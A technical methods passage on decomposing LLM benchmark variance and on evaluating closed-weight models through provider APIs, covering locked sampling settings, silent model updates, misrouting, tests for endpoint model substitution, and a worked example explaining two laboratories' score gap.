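The numerator is the variance between the two laboratories, whose scores are each 3.5 points from the average. The denominator is the variance of all the answers, which comes mostly from differences in item difficulty and from chance. The gap between the laboratories is 7 points in both analyses.

Messing attributed 0.5% of the variance on MMLU to prompt wording, while Romanou and colleagues attributed more than half to prompt changes on the same benchmark. Messing used paraphrases, which are milder changes than the typos and padding Romanou and colleagues used. The two studies also calculated the shares differently. The larger figure includes every change in an individual answer between prompt versions, even if gains on some items cancel losses on others.

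The shares also depend on how repeat runs are handled. An experiment with repeats can report noise separately, as *MedicalHarness* does. Averaging the repeats first would remove that noise from the total and make every other share larger. On the data-processing tasks, the model's share would rise from 36% to 60%, even though the models' scores would be the same. Without repeats, noise can't be separated out, so it is counted in the interactions, the remainder or, in the prompt study, the prompt share.

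### What holds across the studies

The most consistent finding is that settings don't affect every model equally. In Li and colleagues' study, the ranking of models changes with the configuration, and in *MedicalHarness* no harness is best for all five models. Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, although they didn't measure how often an identical rerun would also alter it. A correction measured on one model, such as "add 4 points for this harness", is therefore unreliable for another.

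The shares also vary between benchmarks within each study that reports them separately. Settings accounted for more of the variance than models did on XSTest but not on TruthfulQA, with the same models and settings. An average over benchmarks can hide this variation. For example, the 18% for repeat runs in *MedicalHarness* is the mean of four figures between 8% and 40%.

The studies disagree about whether models or settings matter more, and there is no reason to expect them to agree. The answer depends on how different the models are and how different the settings are, and the experimenter chooses both. The size of the settings' effects may also change as models grow. Li and colleagues tested larger versions of two models in four configurations. On XSTest, the gap between the best and worst configuration fell from 35 to 7 points for Qwen2.5 and from 14 to 2 for Yi-1.5. On TruthfulQA, it grew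 from 49 to 63 points for Qwen2.5 and from 22 to 28 for Yi-1.5. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a share of variance measured on small models may not carry over to large ones.

The figures for noise don't conflict, because they are shares of different quantities. Potatmitis and colleagues attribute 0.6% of the variation in single answers to repeat runs, while *MedicalHarness* attributes 18% of the variation in average scores to noise.

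### Questions to ask of a reported share

- What is the total? A share of the variation in single answers is usually much smaller than a share of the variation in average scores, unless it also counts answers that change from one version to another.
- Which models and levels did the experiment include? If the models were nearly equal, almost any setting will have a large share. It also helps to know whether the result survives without the most extreme level.
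- Did anyone assign the conditions? In leaderboard data, a factor's share may belong to something that tends to occur with it.
- Where did the noise go? If there were no repeat runs, some of it is in another source's share. If there were, the analyst may still need to subtract the noise from the other shares.
- Which interactions does the figure include? An interaction between two settings doesn't by itself change the ranking of models, while one between a model and a setting can.
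- How uncertain is the share? Three models give a poor estimate of how much models vary in general, however many items they answered.
- Are the effects also given in points? A share of 19% could come from harnesses that differ by 1 point or by 20. With the average score for every configuration, readers can calculate the effects themselves, leave out models that don't interest them, and compare the result with the gap they want to explain.

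## Closed-weight models: which assumptions fail and what can still be measured

So far, Lab A and Lab B have run an open model on their own GPUs. With a closed-weight model, they would have to use the provider's service. The provider controls the hardware, the serving software and sometimes the sampling settings, and may change any of them without notice.

A designed experiment assumes that the experimenter can set every factor, that the model stays the same and that each level of a factor means one thing. It also assumes that runs don't affect each other and that their errors are independent and equally variable. All five can fail when the model runs on a provider's service. The laboratories still control what they send and how they score the answers, so they can measure most of what they want to know.

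### Hidden and locked settings

Some services no longer let users set the temperature. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and log-probability options from their requests unless the reasoning effort is "none", a value that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support. Temperature therefore can't be a factor for those two models. GPT-6.1 Terra does support "none", so an experimenter can vary its temperature, but only with reasoning off, and the effect might be different with reasoning on.

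Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature and top-p. Some values return an error, which at least alerts the experimenter. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores these settings. An experiment on temperature would then find an effect close to zero because the temperature never changed. Reasoning effort can fail in the same way. If a model has no "xhigh" level, OpenRouter substitutes "high", so two levels of the factor become one.

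A quick test of whether a setting takes effect is to send one open-ended prompt twenty times at each level and compare how much the answers vary. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of hosted models by TokenRhythm Technologies, used a short probe to check whether endpoints (the addresses at which one provider serves one model) applied the requested settings. Using the probe and the providers' documentation, it put 10 of 37 endpoints in a separate group because they ignored the temperature, added their own system prompt or used 4-bit parameters.

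A setting locked by the service can also give the laboratories one fewer possible cause to test. If the service ignored the temperature setting in both original evaluations, temperature can't explain any of the gap, even if the two configuration files list different values.

Default settings also need care because they can differ between models. A request that doesn't specify reasoning effort runs at medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and at high on Claude Fable 5.2. Because reasoning tokens count towards the output limit, this difference can also change how many answers the limit cuts off.

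The model's reasoning may be hidden. On Claude Fable 5.2, it is encrypted and a transcript doesn't reveal it, according to Anthropic's support site. The service reports why the model stopped, so Lab B could see that the token limit had ended a response, but not whether the model had already found the right answer.

Encryption also makes it harder to share agent runs. If Lab B continues one of Lab A's saved conversations from an unlinked account, the service drops the earlier reasoning, but the request still succeeds. The model continues with less information than it had at Lab A. Re-scoring finished outputs avoids this problem because it doesn't call the model.

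The hardware is also hidden, and it can affect the output. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the company's service in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A software update on the TPUs exposed a bug in the routine that finds the most probable tokens, which could make it pick entirely the wrong tokens with some batch sizes and model setups. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly two other models. In factorial terms, it was an interaction between the chip, the batch size and the model, and an outside laboratory could have observed only the model.

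### Silent updates

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often hosted models change without an announcement. Once an hour, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These values fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so they compared the averages over two adjacent windows of 24 requests. They flagged a change only when the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level.

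In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. None came with an explanation. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers didn't reply and two others declined to give details. At least one flagged change was probably harmless, because the tokens' text changed but their probabilities didn't.

The published table allows a rough estimate of the risk. OpenAI, xAI and Azure account for the three changes to closed models, in a combined 11.3 years of tracking. That is 0.27 changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 1.1 for the other providers. If changes arrive at random, the chance of at least one during a given period is:

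| | One week | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, xAI and Azure | 0.5% | 12% |
| Other providers | 2% | 42% |

Three changes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the strict threshold probably missed small ones. But silent updates seem to be a much bigger problem for comparing scores published months apart than for an experiment that takes a week.

This kind of monitoring costs about 14 cents per endpoint a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a method that needs only the output. It uses the near-ties between tokens that make greedy decoding inconsistent. The experimenter sends many short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one first token.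 Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks such a tie, so that one token appears every time.

They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on 8. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, well above the rate in the earlier study, though the two studies used different endpoints and detection rules.

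The method needs a temperature near 0 and a visible first token. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. GPT-6 Astra does not let users set the temperature and returns no log probabilities, so neither of these inexpensive methods works on it.

### Misrouted requests and model names

A service can also misroute some requests while the model stays the same. In another of the 2025 faults, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests starting on August 5 and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, the share peaked at 0.18%. Two laboratories testing the same model in the same hour through different platforms could have had noticeably different shares of their requests misrouted.

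If every misrouted answer had been wrong, a score of 70% would have fallen by 0.6 points at first and by 11 points in the worst hour. These are upper bounds, and the true effect was probably much smaller. Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and attributes the whole episode to bugs.

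Recording the exact model name for every request is easy and catches some problems. OpenAI's *Changelog* notes that the name gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol, and an alias like this could later point to a different model. Claude Fable 5.2 has an optional beta feature that passes declined requests to an older Claude model. If only one laboratory switched it on, its score would mix answers from two models. But the Together AI case shows that even a full version name can come to point to another model.

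### Repeating a reference configuration

A stronger check is to repeat one fixed configuration, such as Lab A's own setup, throughout the experiment. If its score shifts, the service has probably changed. However, this check can require many answers. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, as before, one run at the start and one at the end would reliably detect only a shift of about 6 points. Four runs at each end would detect a shift of 3 points, but they need 2,400 answers, as many as the eight sets of outputs in the mirrored design.

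Within the experiment, comparing the average scores from two balanced days of eight runs each is a better check than using reference runs, because the difference has a standard error of 0.75 points. Reference runs are therefore most useful for connecting the experiment with earlier or later scores.

The laboratories can also compare results item by item. Lab A's two original runs differed on 24 of 300 items. If a new run of the same configuration differs from the first on 50 items, something has almost certainly changed, even if the total score is still 70%.

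If a provider has replaced the model that Lab B tested in the spring, no new run can measure what that model would have scored with Lab A's settings.

### The same model at different hosts

Most of the evidence on how much hosts differ comes from open models, because many companies serve the same ones. But several companies also offer the leading closed models.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most hosts charged within 5% of the official price for popular models, but their speeds varied far more and their maximum input lengths also differed. Epoch AI found that hosts had noticeably more trouble with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3. This matches its wider experience that new models arrive with bugs that hosts gradually fix. Two laboratories that test a new model a few weeks apart could get different scores for this reason alone.

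A host may also apply undocumented settings. An earlier study by the *API-TAIL* team found that a model developer's endpoint applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, which discourages the model from reusing tokens. This penalty would not appear in either laboratory's configuration file.

The largest differences come from unofficial resellers of closed models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services, used in 187 research papers, and tested three of them in detail. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on the medical benchmark MedQA through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to special prompts with those of known models. A failed test is evidence that the reseller substituted another model, but not proof. A laboratory that used one of these services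 might not find the cause of such a large gap by varying its template and temperature.

If Lab A used the provider's own service and Lab B used a cloud platform, they can make the endpoint a factor. Each laboratory would send the same requests to both endpoints over the same period. This would measure the combined effect of the endpoints' hardware, software and undocumented settings. The laboratories couldn't separate these effects, but they would learn whether the choice of endpoint matters now.

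### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Comparing benchmark scores is an inefficient way to find out whether two endpoints differ, because each answer provides only a right or a wrong. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself. They collect several completions of each prompt from both endpoints and count the positions at which two completions match. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the average numbers of matches between completions from the same endpoint, and $k_{12}$ is the average between completions from different endpoints, the distance is

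$$k_1+k_2-2k_{12}$$

Suppose completions from the same endpoint match at 12 positions on average, and completions from different endpoints match at 10. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If the endpoints produced the same distribution of text, the distance would be close to zero. Shuffling the endpoint labels many times shows how large a distance chance alone would produce.

With about ten completions for each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included compressing the parameters to fewer bits and adding a hidden watermark to the text. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints serving Llama models and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit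 arithmetic, so it would probably miss a difference like the one between Lab A's BF16 and Lab B's FP16.

Later work has tried to detect providers that substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could mix answers from two models at random, or recognise benchmark questions and treat them differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed a test that was better at detecting random mixing when the substitute was a 4-bit version of the same model.

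Such tests usually compare an endpoint with a single reference version of the model, so an honest host can fail them by using a different temperature or system prompt. *API-TAIL* recalibrated the two older tests to accept a range of honest configurations, but they then had no power to detect a cheaper model answering 10% of 200 requests. The paper's own method measures how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts for differences that affect all the answers together, and counts the answers that remain unusual. It wrongly flagged the 26 ordinary honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time, and it detected 10% substitution with a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 cases.

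In one of the three failures, which is relevant to detecting silent updates, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's platform with default settings. The method had no power at 10% substitution and a power of only 0.07 at 25%.

Partial substitution is also a small concern for Lab A and Lab B. If the substitute scores 10 points lower and handles 10% of requests, the score falls by 1 point. And the differences that *API-TAIL* deliberately ignores, such as a host's own system prompt, are ones that could explain their gap. The older comparison of text suits them better, because it detects any difference that changes the output enough. It is also the only one of these four methods that would work on GPT-6 Astra:

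| Method | What it requires | Approximate cost | Works on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking log probabilities | Log probabilities from the service | $0.14 a year, hourly | No |
| Tracking near-ties | Temperature near 0 and a visible first token | $2.20 a year, hourly | No |
| Comparing completions | Text from both endpoints | Under $1 per test | Yes |
| *API-TAIL* | The model's parameters | Under $0.16 per test, plus GPU time | No |

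The costs are for the models and prices in each study, and a model that reasons at length would cost more. A positive result means only that the text from the two endpoints differs, so the laboratories would still have to run the benchmark on both to see whether the scores differ.

### Runs that affect each other

Main effects are defined on the assumption that a configuration's score doesn't depend on which other configurations are running. This assumption can fail on a shared service, because providers limit how many requests or tokens a customer may use in a given time. Suppose the laboratories share an account and run Lab A's limit of 32,000 tokens per response alongside Lab B's limit of 8,000. The longer responses may use up the account's allowance, causing some requests with the 8,000-token limit to fail too. If the harness counts failures as wrong answers, the score with the 8,000-token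 limit depends on what else was running.

Other customers can have the same effect. Chauvin and colleagues sometimes reached OpenRouter's limits because of its users' combined traffic. In Epoch AI's comparison of hosts, rate-limit errors substantially lowered some providers' scores.

This interference appears in the data as error messages that cluster when many runs overlap. The remedy is to limit simultaneous requests, resend the ones that fail, and report any remaining errors separately from wrong answers. Running fewer requests at once makes the experiment take longer, which increases the chance of an update before it ends.

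Stored answers, like those from the gateway in Anand's study, are another form of interference, and logged response identifiers reveal them.

Some dependence will remain, because outsiders can't see the load on the service. Anthropic notes that a provider can dedicate hardware to its own evaluations, while outside evaluators can't easily do so. It advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points on agentic benchmarks until evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

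### Failures that cluster and noise that varies

The usual standard errors assume that each run's error is independent of the others, but service failures tend to cluster. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) reports that a network fault dropped requests to Claude Opus 4.5 and the Sonnet models for 78 minutes on December 14, 2025. During the misrouting of August 2025, follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so an agent that makes a hundred requests for one task could have sent nearly all of them there.

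Failed requests can distort comparisons between settings when they cluster in one run. Suppose 48 requests fail, or 1% of the total across sixteen runs of 300 items. If the failures are spread evenly, each run loses 3 answers and every score drops by about 2 correct answers, or 0.7 points, so the comparisons don't change. If all 48 fall in one run, its score drops by almost 11 points. Each main effect is the difference between two averages of eight scores, so every main effect shifts by about 1.3 points, some up and some down.

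Laboratories can recognise a run damaged by failed requests because many effects that should be zero have about the same size, and their signs match the levels in that run. They should repeat the run, but decide in advance what share of failed requests makes a run invalid. Otherwise they might be tempted to repeat only the runs whose scores surprise them.

Treating each combination of endpoint and day as a block removes differences between days from the comparison of settings. It doesn't remove the effect of a fault that lasts only an hour, which is another reason to shuffle requests from all the configurations together.

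The size of the noise can also differ between configurations. Sampling at a higher temperature usually adds noise to short answers, though the agents in the SWE-bench experiment were no more consistent at temperature 0. In a balanced design with $N$ runs, the variance of a main effect is

$$\frac{4}{N^2}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\sigma_r^2$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation for run $r$'s configuration. Only the average variance matters, so unequal noise does little harm to main effects. But it does affect comparisons within one level. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point at temperature 0 and 2 points at 0.6. With sixteen runs, the main effect of the template has a standard error of 0.8 points. The template's effect at temperature 0 alone has a standard error of 0.7, and at 0.6 it is 1.4. Using the average variance for both would give 1.1, which is too cautious for one and too confident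 for the other. The laboratories can avoid this by repeating runs at both temperatures and estimating the noise separately.

### An open-weight model as a stand-in

Because the laboratories can't change the hardware behind a closed model, they can instead measure the effect of hardware on an open model with a similar score and similar answer lengths. They would run the open model on both of their own setups with the same harness. Eight runs, or 2,400 answers, would estimate the effect with a standard error of about 1.1 points.

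Fu and colleagues found similar variation in token probabilities across models and chips, which offers some support for this approach. They also suggest that evaluators may be able to estimate the effect of this variation from the token probabilities of a single run. When evaluators can't see a closed model's token probabilities, an open-weight model is the closest available substitute.

Testing an open model as a stand-in gives a plausible range for how much ordinary differences in chips and rounding change scores. If several open models changed by less than a point, ordinary rounding would be unlikely to explain a 5-point gap on the closed model. But a stand-in can't reproduce a fault in the provider's own software, so no open model on Lab A's GPUs would have revealed the bug in Anthropic's TPU code.

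### What Lab A and Lab B could conclude

Suppose now that the model in the example is closed. The service accepts a temperature and a token limit, but the hardware (factor E) is hidden. Each laboratory used its own account, in a different month. Let $h$ stand for everything hidden that affected a laboratory's score, including the hardware, the exact version of the model and the load on the service. Apart from noise and interactions among three or more settings, the gap is

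$$\text{gap}=\text{extraction}+\text{template}+\text{temperature}+\text{token limit}+(h_{\text{Lab B}}-h_{\text{Lab A}})$$

In the original scores, the hidden hardware changes only when the laboratory and the date change, so the effects of the three are aliased. A mirror-image design can't separate them, because nobody outside the company can switch the hardware back.

The other four effects remain measurable if the laboratories run a new experiment in parallel. Each runs all eight combinations of template, temperature and token limit during the same hours, in random order, and scores the outputs with both extraction rules. This takes 2,400 answers per laboratory. Within each laboratory, whatever is hidden adds about the same amount to the average at both levels of a setting, so it cancels when they subtract one average from the other. Suppose the results match the earlier example:

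| Comparison | Estimate (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | −4 | below 0.75 |
| Template | −2 | 0.75 |
| Temperature | −1 | 0.75 |
| Token limit | 0 | 0.75 |
| Lab B minus Lab A, same settings | 0 | 0.75 |

The effects of the four settings add up to −7 points, which matches the original gap, so none of it is left to attribute to hidden differences. The last row shows no sign that the two accounts now receive different service. If it did show a difference, the laboratories would know that something about the account, location or route mattered, but not whether it was the hardware.

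The estimate for the original hidden difference is much less precise than those for the settings. The sum of the four effects has a standard error of at least 1.3 points, and the original gap, based on one run by each laboratory, has a standard error of 2.1. Together they give

$$\sqrt{1.3^2+2.1^2}\approx2.5$$

The hidden differences could therefore have contributed up to about 5 points in either direction. More runs today would reduce the 1.3 but not the 2.1, because nobody can repeat the original runs under the original conditions. Only repeat runs that the laboratories saved at the time would reduce the 2.1.

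If the four effects had added up to only −3 points, the laboratories could not have explained the other 4 points, or 1.6 standard errors. Those points could be due to chance, different hardware, an unannounced update or a temporary problem with the service. The laboratories should therefore report them as a single unexplained remainder, not as an effect of hardware.

The laboratories can also use the parallel runs to check whether a setting interacts with the hidden conditions. If the template lowers the score by 2 points at both laboratories, its effect probably doesn't depend on whatever differs between them. If it lowers the score by 5 points at one and raises it by 1 at the other, the average of −2 describes neither well, and the laboratories should report the two effects separately.
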